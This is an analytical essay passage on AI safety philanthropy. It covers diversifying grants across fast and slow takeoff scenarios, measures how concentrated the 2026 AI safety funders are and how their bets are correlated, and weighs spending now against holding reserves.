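*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers the same problem for technical safeguards. Suppose a company uses ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

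Partial overlap in the causes of failure is nearly as harmful as complete overlap. Suppose half of each safeguard's 10% chance of failure comes from one shared cause, such as a sudden jump in capability. All ten then fail together about 5% of the time, and an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general causes of failure, including extreme or discontinuous growth in capability. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, though the overlap varies notably. They advised researchers to often choose a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. Their analysis is theoretical, so a funder can't use it to estimate how strong the correlations are.

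Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) proposed sorting research by its assumptions. Some researchers assume that future AI will work much like today's and test current systems, while others work from first principles. Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. One example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose controversial work rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Looking for such gaps is more informative than counting teams, but how much to spend on each gap still depends on how likely the assumption is and how much the work could achieve.

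### Four reasons to spread effort

People give at least four reasons for spreading effort: diminishing returns, learning, fear of total failure and disagreement between worldviews. Only the first two apply to a donor who cares solely about expected impact, the average good done across all possible outcomes.

Work on each scenario has diminishing returns, but this gives a donor a reason to split money between scenarios only if the donor's budget is large enough to change where extra money does the most good. Someone adding a tenth of a unit to a field that already has 120 units should normally give it all to the scenario where it does the most good.

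Funding several approaches to learn which one works helps only if the results arrive in time. Suppose a funder has 100 units and two approaches, exactly one of which works. Putting all 100 units into one at random gives the working approach 50 units on average. Spending 10 units on each, then the remaining 80 on the one that works, gives it 90. But if takeoff comes before the results and the 80 units go unused, the working approach gets only 10. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if its results have a better than even chance of arriving in time, which is much more likely before takeoff or during a slow one.

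**Fear of total failure** does not give a donor a reason to diversify their own grants. An investor who loses everything can't invest again, but Karnofsky pointed out in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that a donor faces no such special penalty for doing no good. An expected-impact donor does care about catastrophe, but that depends on whether the whole field fails, not on whether the donor's own grants do. Suppose others already fund five slow-takeoff projects and no fast-takeoff ones, with the same odds as before. A donor who adds one of each raises the chance of at least one success by about 22 percentage points, while a donor who adds two fast-takeoff projects raises it by 32 points, even though those two grants are much more likely to fail together.

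**Disagreement between worldviews** is a reason to spread effort only for people who doubt that they can measure all kinds of good on one scale. This reason matters in practice because the field's best-known philanthropic funder officially follows it.

### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined worldview diversification as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the organization finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of very debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving, such as helping the world's poorest people, reducing animal suffering or preventing global catastrophes. The beliefs can concern facts, values or how to reason under uncertainty.

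Diminishing returns are part of the case for diversifying. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while an equal split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky did not insist on equal shares. If the tenfold rule held at every scale, the best split would give the favored worldview about 53% of the money and achieve nearly 16 units.

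The other part is ethical. Karnofsky imagined people with incompatible values making an agreement before knowing which of them would become rich. They might agree that whoever became rich would fund everyone's main causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By the tenfold rule, the rich person would then achieve about half as much by their own values as they could have, while the others would gain a great deal.

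Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, puts more weight on the idea that some values share no common scale. It accepts that the policy will fail to maximize impact by any single standard, so a donor who has chosen a standard has no reason to follow this part of the argument. Coefficient Giving also thinks that smaller donors and donors with more conviction may reasonably focus on one area. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) objects to dividing money between worldviews and letting them negotiate, because the resulting tradeoffs depend on arbitrary factors such as bargaining skill. It proposes instead that funders estimate how much they value each kind of outcome and use those values consistently.

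The ethical argument applies poorly to takeoff speed, which is a question of fact. Two people who both want to prevent an AI catastrophe can measure fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff work on the same scale, even if they disagree about the odds. The policy also doesn't ensure that projects cover different takeoff scenarios. Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Work on AI catastrophe falls mainly under the second, so a funder could balance all four and still have every AI grant depend on a slow takeoff.

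### Which work suits which scenario

To judge which takeoff scenarios a project would help in, a funder has to ask how long its benefits take to arrive and who would otherwise do the work. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect*, an essay on reducing existential risk from AI, argues that the answer to the second question changes the purpose of technical research. In a fast takeoff, people already worried about AI catastrophe will do most of the alignment research that ever happens, so they should try to solve the problem themselves. In a slow takeoff, less powerful systems will show many of the same problems first and companies will work on them for commercial reasons, so researchers worried about catastrophe should predict what companies will neglect and work on that.

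| Kind of work | Scenario it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for halting or isolating a model within hours | Fast | In a slow takeoff, companies and regulators have time to work out a response |
| Attempts at a complete alignment solution before takeoff | Fast | Few new researchers can join in time |
| Finding safety problems that companies will neglect | Slow | Companies need time to solve the other problems |
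| Treaties, new regulators and doctoral training started from scratch | Slow | They take years to produce results |
| Aid for displaced workers, adjusted to observed job losses | Slow | Officials need time to see the losses and respond |
| Protecting models against theft | Robust | A stolen model is dangerous at either speed |
| Independent testing of models | Robust, if the testers are ready before takeoff | Companies and governments need to know what a model can do at either speed |
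| Safety methods that cost developers little | Robust | Developers face pressure to skip expensive methods at either speed |

These placements are judgments about typical projects, and many could change. For example, researchers trained for a slow takeoff are also useful in a fast one if they graduate before it starts. Factors other than takeoff speed can also make a project useless. *Foundational beliefs* (2026), an essay on safety strategy, calls for a portfolio in which some work, such as transparency rules for AI companies, helps in many futures, while other work, such as ways to verify a treaty pausing AI, is vital in some and irrelevant in others. In its examples, a project's usefulness depends on politics, including whether the United States and China are at war. A portfolio split equally between fast and slow takeoff could still depend entirely on the two countries cooperating.

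### A test of the sorting

*What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (Addison, 2021) was written for another purpose, but its priorities give a rough check on the table. Addison had long expected a fast takeoff that would leave one dominant AI developer. The priorities for that case were to make leading AI companies care about safety, to solve alignment as rigorously as possible because there would be only one chance, and, less certainly, to make governments care in case they nationalized the companies. Addison had since come to think a slow takeoff with many powerful developers was about as plausible, but was much less sure what to do about it. Rigorous alignment work seemed less necessary in that case, and the bigger worries were that companies would have more money at stake in ignoring safety, that private interests would capture governments, and that competition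 would lower standards. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had also linked slow takeoff to a world with many developers, but saw advantages in it, including a more stable balance of power.

Replies to the post challenged the division. An alignment researcher argued that alignment research was a top priority at both speeds, because a ten-year takeoff doesn't help if the problem takes eleven years to solve, and people can have a faulty system for a long time without knowing how to fix it. The researcher also wanted safety to require few extra resources at both speeds. In a fast takeoff, some developers will commit those resources and others won't, and the more safety requires, the more likely a careless developer is to win. In a slow takeoff, many developers might accept 1% more training time, but few would accept a hundred times as much computing power and three extra years of testing.

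Another commenter doubted that companies would be harder to persuade in a slow takeoff, since small accidents could alarm the public and lead to regulation. Addison replied that a small company might give up 10% of its budget for safety, but a trillion-dollar company would do so only under heavy public pressure.

The exchange supports classifying cheap safety methods as robust work, and Addison's worries about captured governments and falling standards fit under slow takeoff. But "alignment research" is too broad to fit in one category. Addison agreed that it was a top priority at both speeds but thought that the best kind shifted from abstract theory toward work on neural networks. The researcher suspected that this shift had more to do with timelines, or with an assumption that AI would keep its present design, than with takeoff speed. Persuading companies is also useful at both speeds,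 since it could prepare a few leaders for one decision in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one its effects would have to last through years of commercial pressure.

### The case for robust work

If the odds and the categories are both so uncertain, a funder might prefer projects that are useful at any takeoff speed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) described a version of this strategy at Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They wanted "anytime" measures, which a company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. They therefore concentrated on additions to the way companies already build AI, such as better human and AI oversight during training, monitoring, and limits on what a model can access. They left out foundational research that could take many years, though they acknowledged that it might make AI safer.

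Shah and colleagues chose this approach mainly because they thought it plausible that AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030. But the approach also allows for a fast takeoff. If automated research sped up progress, AI would have to do more of the safety work so that it could keep up. The approach does assume continuity, meaning that a given increase in computing power and research effort should not produce a huge jump in general ability. Shah and colleagues cited research in which overall benchmark scores were predictable to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. They found only a few tasks on which a model had gone from chance to above 90% in one step. This is reasonable evidence against large jumps under the current way of building AI, but if a very different method replaced it, they would have to rethink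 the approach. "Anytime" measures therefore suit short timelines whether takeoff is fast or slow, but they are less dependable if takeoff is discontinuous or begins decades from now.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published in 2026, favors investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, or came from an entirely different method. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends and forums for international coordination. The report argues that an institution with these abilities can adapt to technology that nobody predicted, but acknowledges that most of its research agenda will not matter under the shortest timelines. Takeoff speed creates a similar problem. A testing institute that already has staff and access to models is useful whether takeoff is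 fast or slow. If it is still hiring when takeoff begins, it can help in a slow takeoff but not in one that lasts six weeks.

The RAND report also suggests that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that help in easier ones. If so, some fast-takeoff work is more robust than it looks. A company that can isolate a dangerous model within an hour could use the same procedure in a ten-year takeoff. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a version of Forethought's note on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that research aimed at early AI builds a community that could switch to other problems if AI came later. Fast-takeoff work still can't replace slow-takeoff work, which deals with some different problems. For example, a shutdown procedure would not reduce the influence a company had gained over its regulator during eight years of slow takeoff.

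### Useful everywhere, decisive nowhere

Work chosen to suit every scenario may not be enough in any of them. A verification system for a pause treaty could decide the outcome in some futures but is useless in many others, so a funder who insisted on work that suits every scenario would never pay for it. Flexibility can also make a project less effective, since researchers who avoid relying on any particular AI design may miss the best way to control the systems that companies build.

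With constant returns, a robust project is better than one that works only in a fast takeoff if its effectiveness, as a fraction of the specialized project's, is greater than the probability of a fast takeoff. If the specialized project has a 40% chance of success in a fast takeoff, and fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, the robust project needs more than a 20% chance of success at each speed. If a fast takeoff is 80% likely, it needs more than 32%. Robust work is therefore most attractive to people who are most uncertain about takeoff speed.

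The objection is stronger for small budgets when success requires a minimum amount of work. Suppose success in each of two scenarios takes 10 units of specialized work, and a unit of robust work counts as 0.6 units in both.

| Budget | All specialized work | All robust work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | Success in one scenario | 6 effective units in each, so success in neither |
| 17 units | Success in one scenario | 10.2 effective units in each, so success in both |
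| 20 units | Success in both | Success in both |

With 10 units, robust work isn't enough to succeed in either scenario, but with 17 it is the only way to succeed in both. If a unit of robust work counted for less than half a unit in each scenario, it would never be the way to cover both with the fewest units. A small funder can avoid falling short if others already fund robust work, because its contribution may then take the total past the threshold.

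### Abundant money and uncorrelated bets

In 2026, foundations were giving more, and Anthropic's stock market listing was likely to create many new donors. Some people in effective altruism argued that this should change how the field thinks about diversification. As money becomes plentiful, they argued, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong projects to leaving out good ones, especially those whose value is hard to explain or measure in advance. They proposed making many small, uncorrelated bets on unfamiliar approaches and giving more money to those that did well.

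Diminishing returns support the first part of this. If ten times as much money does twice as much good, raising a budget from $100 million to $1 billion adds only as much good as the first $100 million did. The extra $900 million is on average one ninth as effective per dollar, so an overlooked project could be much worse than the field's existing work and still deserve funding. This is an ordinary expected-value argument, although supporters presented uncorrelated bets as an alternative to maximizing expected value. It depends on money being abundant relative to good projects. Coefficient Giving cautioned in 2026 that potential new philanthropic money was small compared with the world's tractable problems, though a single field such as AI safety could still run short of good projects.

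The case for responding to these omissions with uncorrelated bets is weaker. A project can be uncorrelated with others because it has no effect. Projects with unusual methods also don't necessarily cover different takeoff speeds. Supporters suggested citizens' assemblies and campaign finance reform, arguing that healthier democracies would regulate AI better. Both would probably take years to change how a country governs AI, so they are slow-takeoff bets, even though the argument started from short timelines. Supporters also proposed judging each experiment after 6 to 12 months, but a fast takeoff that began with the first grant could be over by then. An unfamiliar project would fill a gap in preparations for fast takeoff only if it produced something usable before takeoff started.

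## How concentrated the funders are and how their bets move together

Projects that look unrelated can still fail together if the same few people chose and funded them. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles thirteen AI safety funders as of November 1. Manifund, which runs a website where people publicly post grant proposals, is one of the thirteen. Most of the bulletin's figures for 2026 are forecasts, targets or estimates.

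| Funder | Expected giving to AI safety in 2026 | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Coefficient's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Manifund's estimate; the foundation was finalizing over $130 million in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
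| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Target; Astralis had raised over $60 million by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Main round only; results of smaller rounds still to come |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | Private communication; a Manifund database estimates $25 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
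| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Projected from grants up to November 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million | Estimated from a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $8 million | Projected from donations up to November 1 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Estimated from what its predecessor had left |

The table leaves out AI companies' own safety teams, government programs and some smaller funders.

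### How the largest funders work

Coefficient Giving has 217 staff, and its grantmakers find most projects through their own research. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, noted that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own. Tuna also chairs Coefficient.

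The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its AI resilience program, which covers model safety as well as defenses against biological and cyber threats. As of November 1, the foundation had not published a list of the program's grants, and AI safety groups had no way to apply for a grant.

Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation mainly direct other people's money. Longview designs giving plans for wealthy donors, recommends grants to them, and runs its own funds. Astralis, which has British and Swedish branches, pools money from well over a dozen donors and reports that none dominates. It focuses on Europe and Asia, including China.

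The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons organize grant rounds in which part-time evaluators read applications and recommend grants. A few wealthy people and funds pay for the grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was SFF's only funder until Moskovitz joined in 2026.

### Measuring concentration

By these figures the thirteen funders will give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and Coefficient will give 54% of it. Economists often measure this kind of concentration with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squared shares. A single funder would score 1, and four equal funders would score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would have the same score.

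The index here is 0.33, about what three equal funders would produce. Coefficient's share alone contributes 0.29 of that 0.33, so adding or removing small funders barely changes the index.

The true figure could be closer to two funders. That would be the case if the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it was finalizing in June, Astralis gives only the $60 million it had raised by August, and Longview and Macroscopic repeat their 2025 giving of $60 million and $30 million. Coefficient's share would then be 67%, and the index would be 0.47, equivalent to 2.1 funders.

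Some money appears in the table twice. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organization, $25.6 million in three-year support, and BlueDot's own grants have a separate row. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, and Manifund's figure for the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, includes the same money. Manifund thought overlaps like these shouldn't change the overall picture, which seems right because Coefficient is so far ahead of the other funders.

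Unpublished grants matter more. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that the funder had committed $352 million to AI safety work in August alone. When Manifund checked, Coefficient's public lists for the two relevant funds showed only about $287 million for all of 2026. The lists left out its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution. Combining the published $287 million with the other funders' expected totals would put Coefficient's share at 25%, less than half the real figure.

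### Why thirteen funders are not thirteen independent bets

Some of the thirteen funders share a source of money. Moskovitz supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, and Tallinn supplied the rest. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If these sums are added to Coefficient's total, Moskovitz and his wife account for about 56% of the field's funding.

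This overlap raises the index only from 0.33 to 0.35. It matters more to an organization that applies to SFF to reduce its reliance on Moskovitz, because 46% of SFF's money now comes from him.

Coefficient also influences money that it doesn't control. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Coefficient grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year. Coefficient was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give.

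Even funders with separate fortunes can make the same mistakes. Suppose the results of every funder's grants are equally uncertain, and the results of any two funders have a correlation of ρ. A ρ of 0 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they always rise and fall together. If H is the Herfindahl index, the field is only as diversified as this number of equal, independent funders:

1 / (H + ρ(1 − H))

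| Correlation between funders | Equivalent number of funders with 2026 shares | Equivalent number if all thirteen were the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

If the results of thirteen equal funders had a correlation of 0.5, those funders would be less diversified than today's unequal funders would be with uncorrelated results. The real correlation is unknown. The formula also treats each funder's whole budget as a single bet, so it understates the diversification of a large funder that hedges. If Coefficient supported work for both fast and slow takeoff, it could be better diversified than ten small funders that all expected the same speed.

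### Shared beliefs about takeoff

Many people in the field learned about AI risk from the same few writers. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute produced most of the early influential articles. Both thought it likely that AI progress would accelerate sharply at some point. The chapter also cites a criticism of AI safety as a "near-monoculture". If funders absorbed this expectation of sharp acceleration, they could all neglect slow takeoff. That history is only weak evidence about grants in 2026, since Paul Christiano's case for gradual takeoff has been well known in the field since 2018.

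A budget divided by takeoff scenario would be better evidence, but neither Manifund's bulletin nor Coefficient's account of its expansion includes one. The nearest thing is a team that Claire Zabel started at Coefficient last year to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. Coefficient's other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across timelines, so the division is by timeline rather than takeoff speed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has separate tracks, but its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines the special ones by the values of freedom and fairness.

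We therefore have to infer how correlated the funders' bets are from what they support, whom they consult and what they own. Their stated interests suggest some variety. Tallinn wants to support off-switches for AI, which would be especially useful in a fast takeoff, and liability laws, which would probably take years to have much effect. Astralis supports safety organizations and international cooperation in Europe and Asia, and most of this work would need a slow takeoff to mature. But the funders list these topics without amounts, so we can't tell how much money depends on either speed.

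Funders may also change their minds together, because they can all see the same evidence. Coefficient attributed its faster spending partly to shorter timelines, citing AI's progress at coding, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI at work. If funders all start to favor projects that finish within two years, the field will have fewer projects suited to a slow takeoff, even though no new evidence about takeoff speed prompted the change.

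### Shared evaluators

Funders who disagree about takeoff may still ask the same people which projects are good. At least three of the fifteen evaluators Lightcone Commons has named had recently worked for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander as recommenders, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Mowshowitz and Nate Soares. Both rounds also had anonymous recommenders, so the overlap could be larger.

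Funders are also linked through staff and referrals. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. The former head of that program moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that the funder advised over 20 individual donors and could connect them with Zhang's fund and Longview. Donors who followed that advice would be a new source of money, but their funding decisions would not be fully independent of existing funders' views.

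Funders also support some of the same organizations. Muehlhauser wrote that many of SFF's latest grantees had already received grants from Coefficient, so if one of those organizations fails, both funders' bets on it fail. The overlap doesn't show that SFF's evaluators copied Coefficient's, since a good project should impress both.

### Shared assets

A donor's budget depends on what the donor owns, and more and more of the money that might go to AI safety is in AI companies' shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic also plans to set aside 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, for a public benefit fund.

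The value of the Anthropic founders' 80% giving pledge depends on the company's share price. In March, the pledge was worth $37.8 billion, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient. By October it was worth almost $80 billion, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The founders had not promised more, and a fall in the share price could reverse the gain. They can also withdraw the pledge, as Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Anthropic also matches employees' donations at up to 3 to 1, so the share price affects those as well.

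AI shares may be worth most in a fast takeoff, when donors would have the least time to spend the money. Investors pay more for an AI company when they expect its systems to improve quickly and do more valuable work, so early signs of a fast takeoff would probably raise share prices, unless investors feared a disaster or expected governments to seize the companies. But donors would need time to sell their shares and choose grants, and the organizations they funded would need time to hire people. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so a two-month takeoff that began this December would end before they could use most of their shares to fund anything.

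Suppose donors hold AI shares worth $1 billion. In a fast takeoff the shares triple to $3 billion, but grantmakers have time to approve only $500 million. In a slow takeoff the shares lose half their value, and donors have years to spend the remaining $500 million. They spend $500 million either way. With $1 billion in assets unaffected by AI, they would spend the same $500 million in the fast takeoff and the full $1 billion in the slow one. AI shares do better if donors can quickly buy something useful, such as computing power.

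The link between takeoff speed and share prices is also less certain than the example assumes. AI companies could become just as valuable in a slow takeoff by gradually taking over more of the economy. A competitor could also overtake Anthropic in a fast takeoff and make its shares almost worthless.

Many donors own similar shares, so they may all become rich at the same time. Because of diminishing returns, each dollar they give would then do less good in the scenarios where they gain the most. The OpenAI Foundation has much the same exposure through its stake in OpenAI, although OpenAI competes with the company whose shares these donors own, and one could prosper at the other's expense.

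Coefficient Giving announced in October that when it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, its standard practice is now to donate the shares immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, this is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect. The practice does not cover donors' fortunes, so if Anthropic's founders gave through Coefficient, its budget would depend partly on Anthropic's share price.

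### What Anthropic's donors could change

Nobody knows how much of the Anthropic money will go to AI safety. Pollard described nonprofits in global health and animal welfare preparing to compete for it, and Transformer expected some to go to political campaigns. As an illustration, if the founders gave away $112 billion over ten years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive an average of $1.12 billion a year, more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

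If all of this went through Coefficient, its share of the field's funding would rise to 71%, and the field would be as concentrated as one with 1.9 equal funders. If each of the seven founders set up a separate foundation of the same size, Coefficient's share would fall to 34%, and the equivalent number of equal funders would rise to 6.7. That 6.7 overstates how independent the funders would be, because longtime colleagues would run the seven foundations with money from the same company.

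Coefficient is well placed to attract this money. Smith called it a favorite of Anthropic executives, though Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Transformer warned that if Anthropic's employees gave billions to groups that share their worldview, that worldview would become even more dominant.

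### The case for one large funder

One large funder can make grants that a dozen small ones would struggle to put together. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution is about two and a half times SFF's entire main round, which covered 115 grants. Coefficient has also become faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation.

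SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30, more than five months later. A three-month takeoff could begin and end within that time. Small funders can move quickly, but not with $10 million. BlueDot, for example, decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average.

Coefficient's staff have also been making AI grants since 2015 and have private information about how past grantees performed. New foundations would need to spend years learning the same things or hire its staff.

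More funders also make it easier for a harmful project to find money. This is a version of the *unilateralist's curse*, where any one of several people can act alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project and a 40% chance of mistakenly rejecting a good one.

| | One funder | Three independent funders |
|---|---|---|
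| Chance that a harmful project gets money | 10% | 27% |
| Chance that a good project gets none | 40% | 6% |

Adding funders clearly helps if bad projects only waste money, but it is less attractive if they could do lasting damage, as a publicity campaign would if it turned one political party against AI regulation.

### The case against it

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) makes the most detailed case for splitting up the money. Jack Lewars runs a donor advisory service and a small grantmaking fund, and acknowledged a conflict of interest. Lewars's main complaint is that many grantees have no funder who could replace Coefficient if it withdrew. Lewars had also been in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Projects chosen that way will tend to share Coefficient's assumptions even before Coefficient has read a proposal.

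A large funder's mistakes are also hard for others to offset. Suppose half of the field's money should go to fast-takeoff work, but Coefficient spends only 10% of its own money on it. The other twelve funders would then have to spend 97% of theirs on fast takeoff to bring the total to half. They would also have to know about the mistake, which is difficult when Coefficient doesn't publish its spending by scenario.

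Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to recognize that better AI had made technical safety research more productive, and in October 2025 it was still catching up. Meanwhile, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had independently supported some of that research. Coefficient Giving also wrote that it could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was recruiting donors when it made this estimate, which predates the large increase in its own giving. Still, one plausible reason for the gap is that some policy groups can't take most of their money from a single foundation, and some conservative ones need conservative donors.

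Lewars proposes countering the unilateralist's curse with a handful of large, professional funders that consult each other. That would catch some harmful projects, but it would also make the funders' decisions more alike. A better compromise might be for funders to share facts about applicants, such as a history of misusing grants, but forecast takeoff independently.

### Remedies already tried

Several funders have tried to divide decisions among more people or to draw on different sources of money. The four that have gone furthest are SFF, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and Astralis, which together expect to give about 12% of the 2026 total.

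In 2026 SFF used twelve recommenders, with a separate group for each of its three tracks. The recommenders compete to persuade the funders, so a project can get money because one recommender thinks highly of it. This process led SFF to recommend $31.2 million in its Freedom Track, more than in any other track, although it had expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million there. A single office setting the budget in advance would probably have divided the money very differently.

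*SFF is very suboptimal*, by a recommender from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2026 round, calls the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, and guesses that its grants achieved somewhat over half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. The company that runs SFF also declined to process some grants that recommenders had supported. SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that the company first asked a panel of outside organizations for opinions on disputed grants. Those opinions were not binding, but consulting one panel about every recommender's disputed choices makes the recommenders less independent of one another. The money for the main round still comes from Moskovitz and Tallinn, regardless of the number of recommenders.

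A regrantor gives away part of a funder's money without asking permission for each grant. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants outside its main rounds. Manifund also has regrantors and can pay out their grants within days. That speed would help in a fast takeoff, and regrantors with unusual views of takeoff can act on them. But most of these grants are small. Manifund expects to move about $8 million in 2026, or 0.4% of the field's total, and no grant there exceeds $500,000. If funders choose regrantors from among people they already know, the regrantors' grants may also resemble the funders' own.

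Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. This reduces conflicts of interest and should make its budget less dependent on AI share prices, although the rule as Manifund describes it doesn't exclude outside investors who own such shares. The rule also doesn't prevent Astralis from sharing other funders' beliefs or relying on the same evaluators.

Some grantees have similar rules. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. If most new donations come from Anthropic's founders, organizations like METR will have to refuse them and may rely more heavily on Coefficient. If Coefficient begins to pool the founders' money with Good Ventures' money, these organizations may have to consider refusing some of its grants too.

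## Spending now or holding reserves for a sudden takeoff

Donors with AI shares have to decide when to give as well as what to support. *Reserves* are money that a funder deliberately keeps back to spend later, possibly during a takeoff. In a simple comparison between spending a dollar today and spending it during takeoff, holding is better if

growth × extra value × deployable share > 1

Growth is how many dollars one dollar held today becomes by the time takeoff starts. Extra value is the good a dollar does during takeoff divided by the good it does today. The deployable share is the part of the reserve that the funder can turn into useful work before takeoff ends.

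Suppose a reserve grows by a factor of 1.5 before takeoff, and a dollar spent during takeoff is worth three times as much as a dollar spent now. Suppose also that a funder could deploy 10% of its reserve in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one. Each dollar held is then worth 0.45 in a fast takeoff and 3.6 in a slow one, compared with 1 for a dollar spent now. Holding is better on average unless a fast takeoff is more than about 83% likely. If money has no extra value during takeoff, a held dollar is worth 0.15 in a fast takeoff and 1.2 in a slow one, and the threshold falls to about 19%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

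If a reserved dollar grows to $1.50 and each dollar spent later is worth three times as much as one spent now, holding breaks even when the funder can deploy 22% of its reserve. A funder that could deploy 25% even in a fast takeoff would therefore do better to hold the dollar, however likely a fast takeoff is.

In a fast takeoff, the limit on how much of its reserve a funder can spend may be a fixed sum rather than a percentage. If a funder can get at most $50 million to useful projects within six weeks, it can use the first $50 million of its reserve, and the rest is useless in that scenario. Someone who is sure of a fast takeoff could therefore still sensibly keep a small reserve.

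### Cook and Corlouer's model

The two-date comparison leaves out when takeoff comes and how work builds up over the years. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled both. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder chooses how much to spend, aiming to maximize the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, turns out well. The model works as follows:

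1. Capital earns a return and shrinks as the funder spends it. It starts at $4 billion and grows at 20% a year, slowing to 8.5%.
2. Spending on research adds to a stock of knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. The yearly addition is proportional to spending to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending adds only 23% more. The stock loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes.
3. Spending on influence adds to a stock of control over how others develop AI. The power here is 0.2, so doubling the spending adds 15% more. Without upkeep, influence halves in about 2.8 years. Competition also makes it more expensive, up to 50 times its 2015 price.
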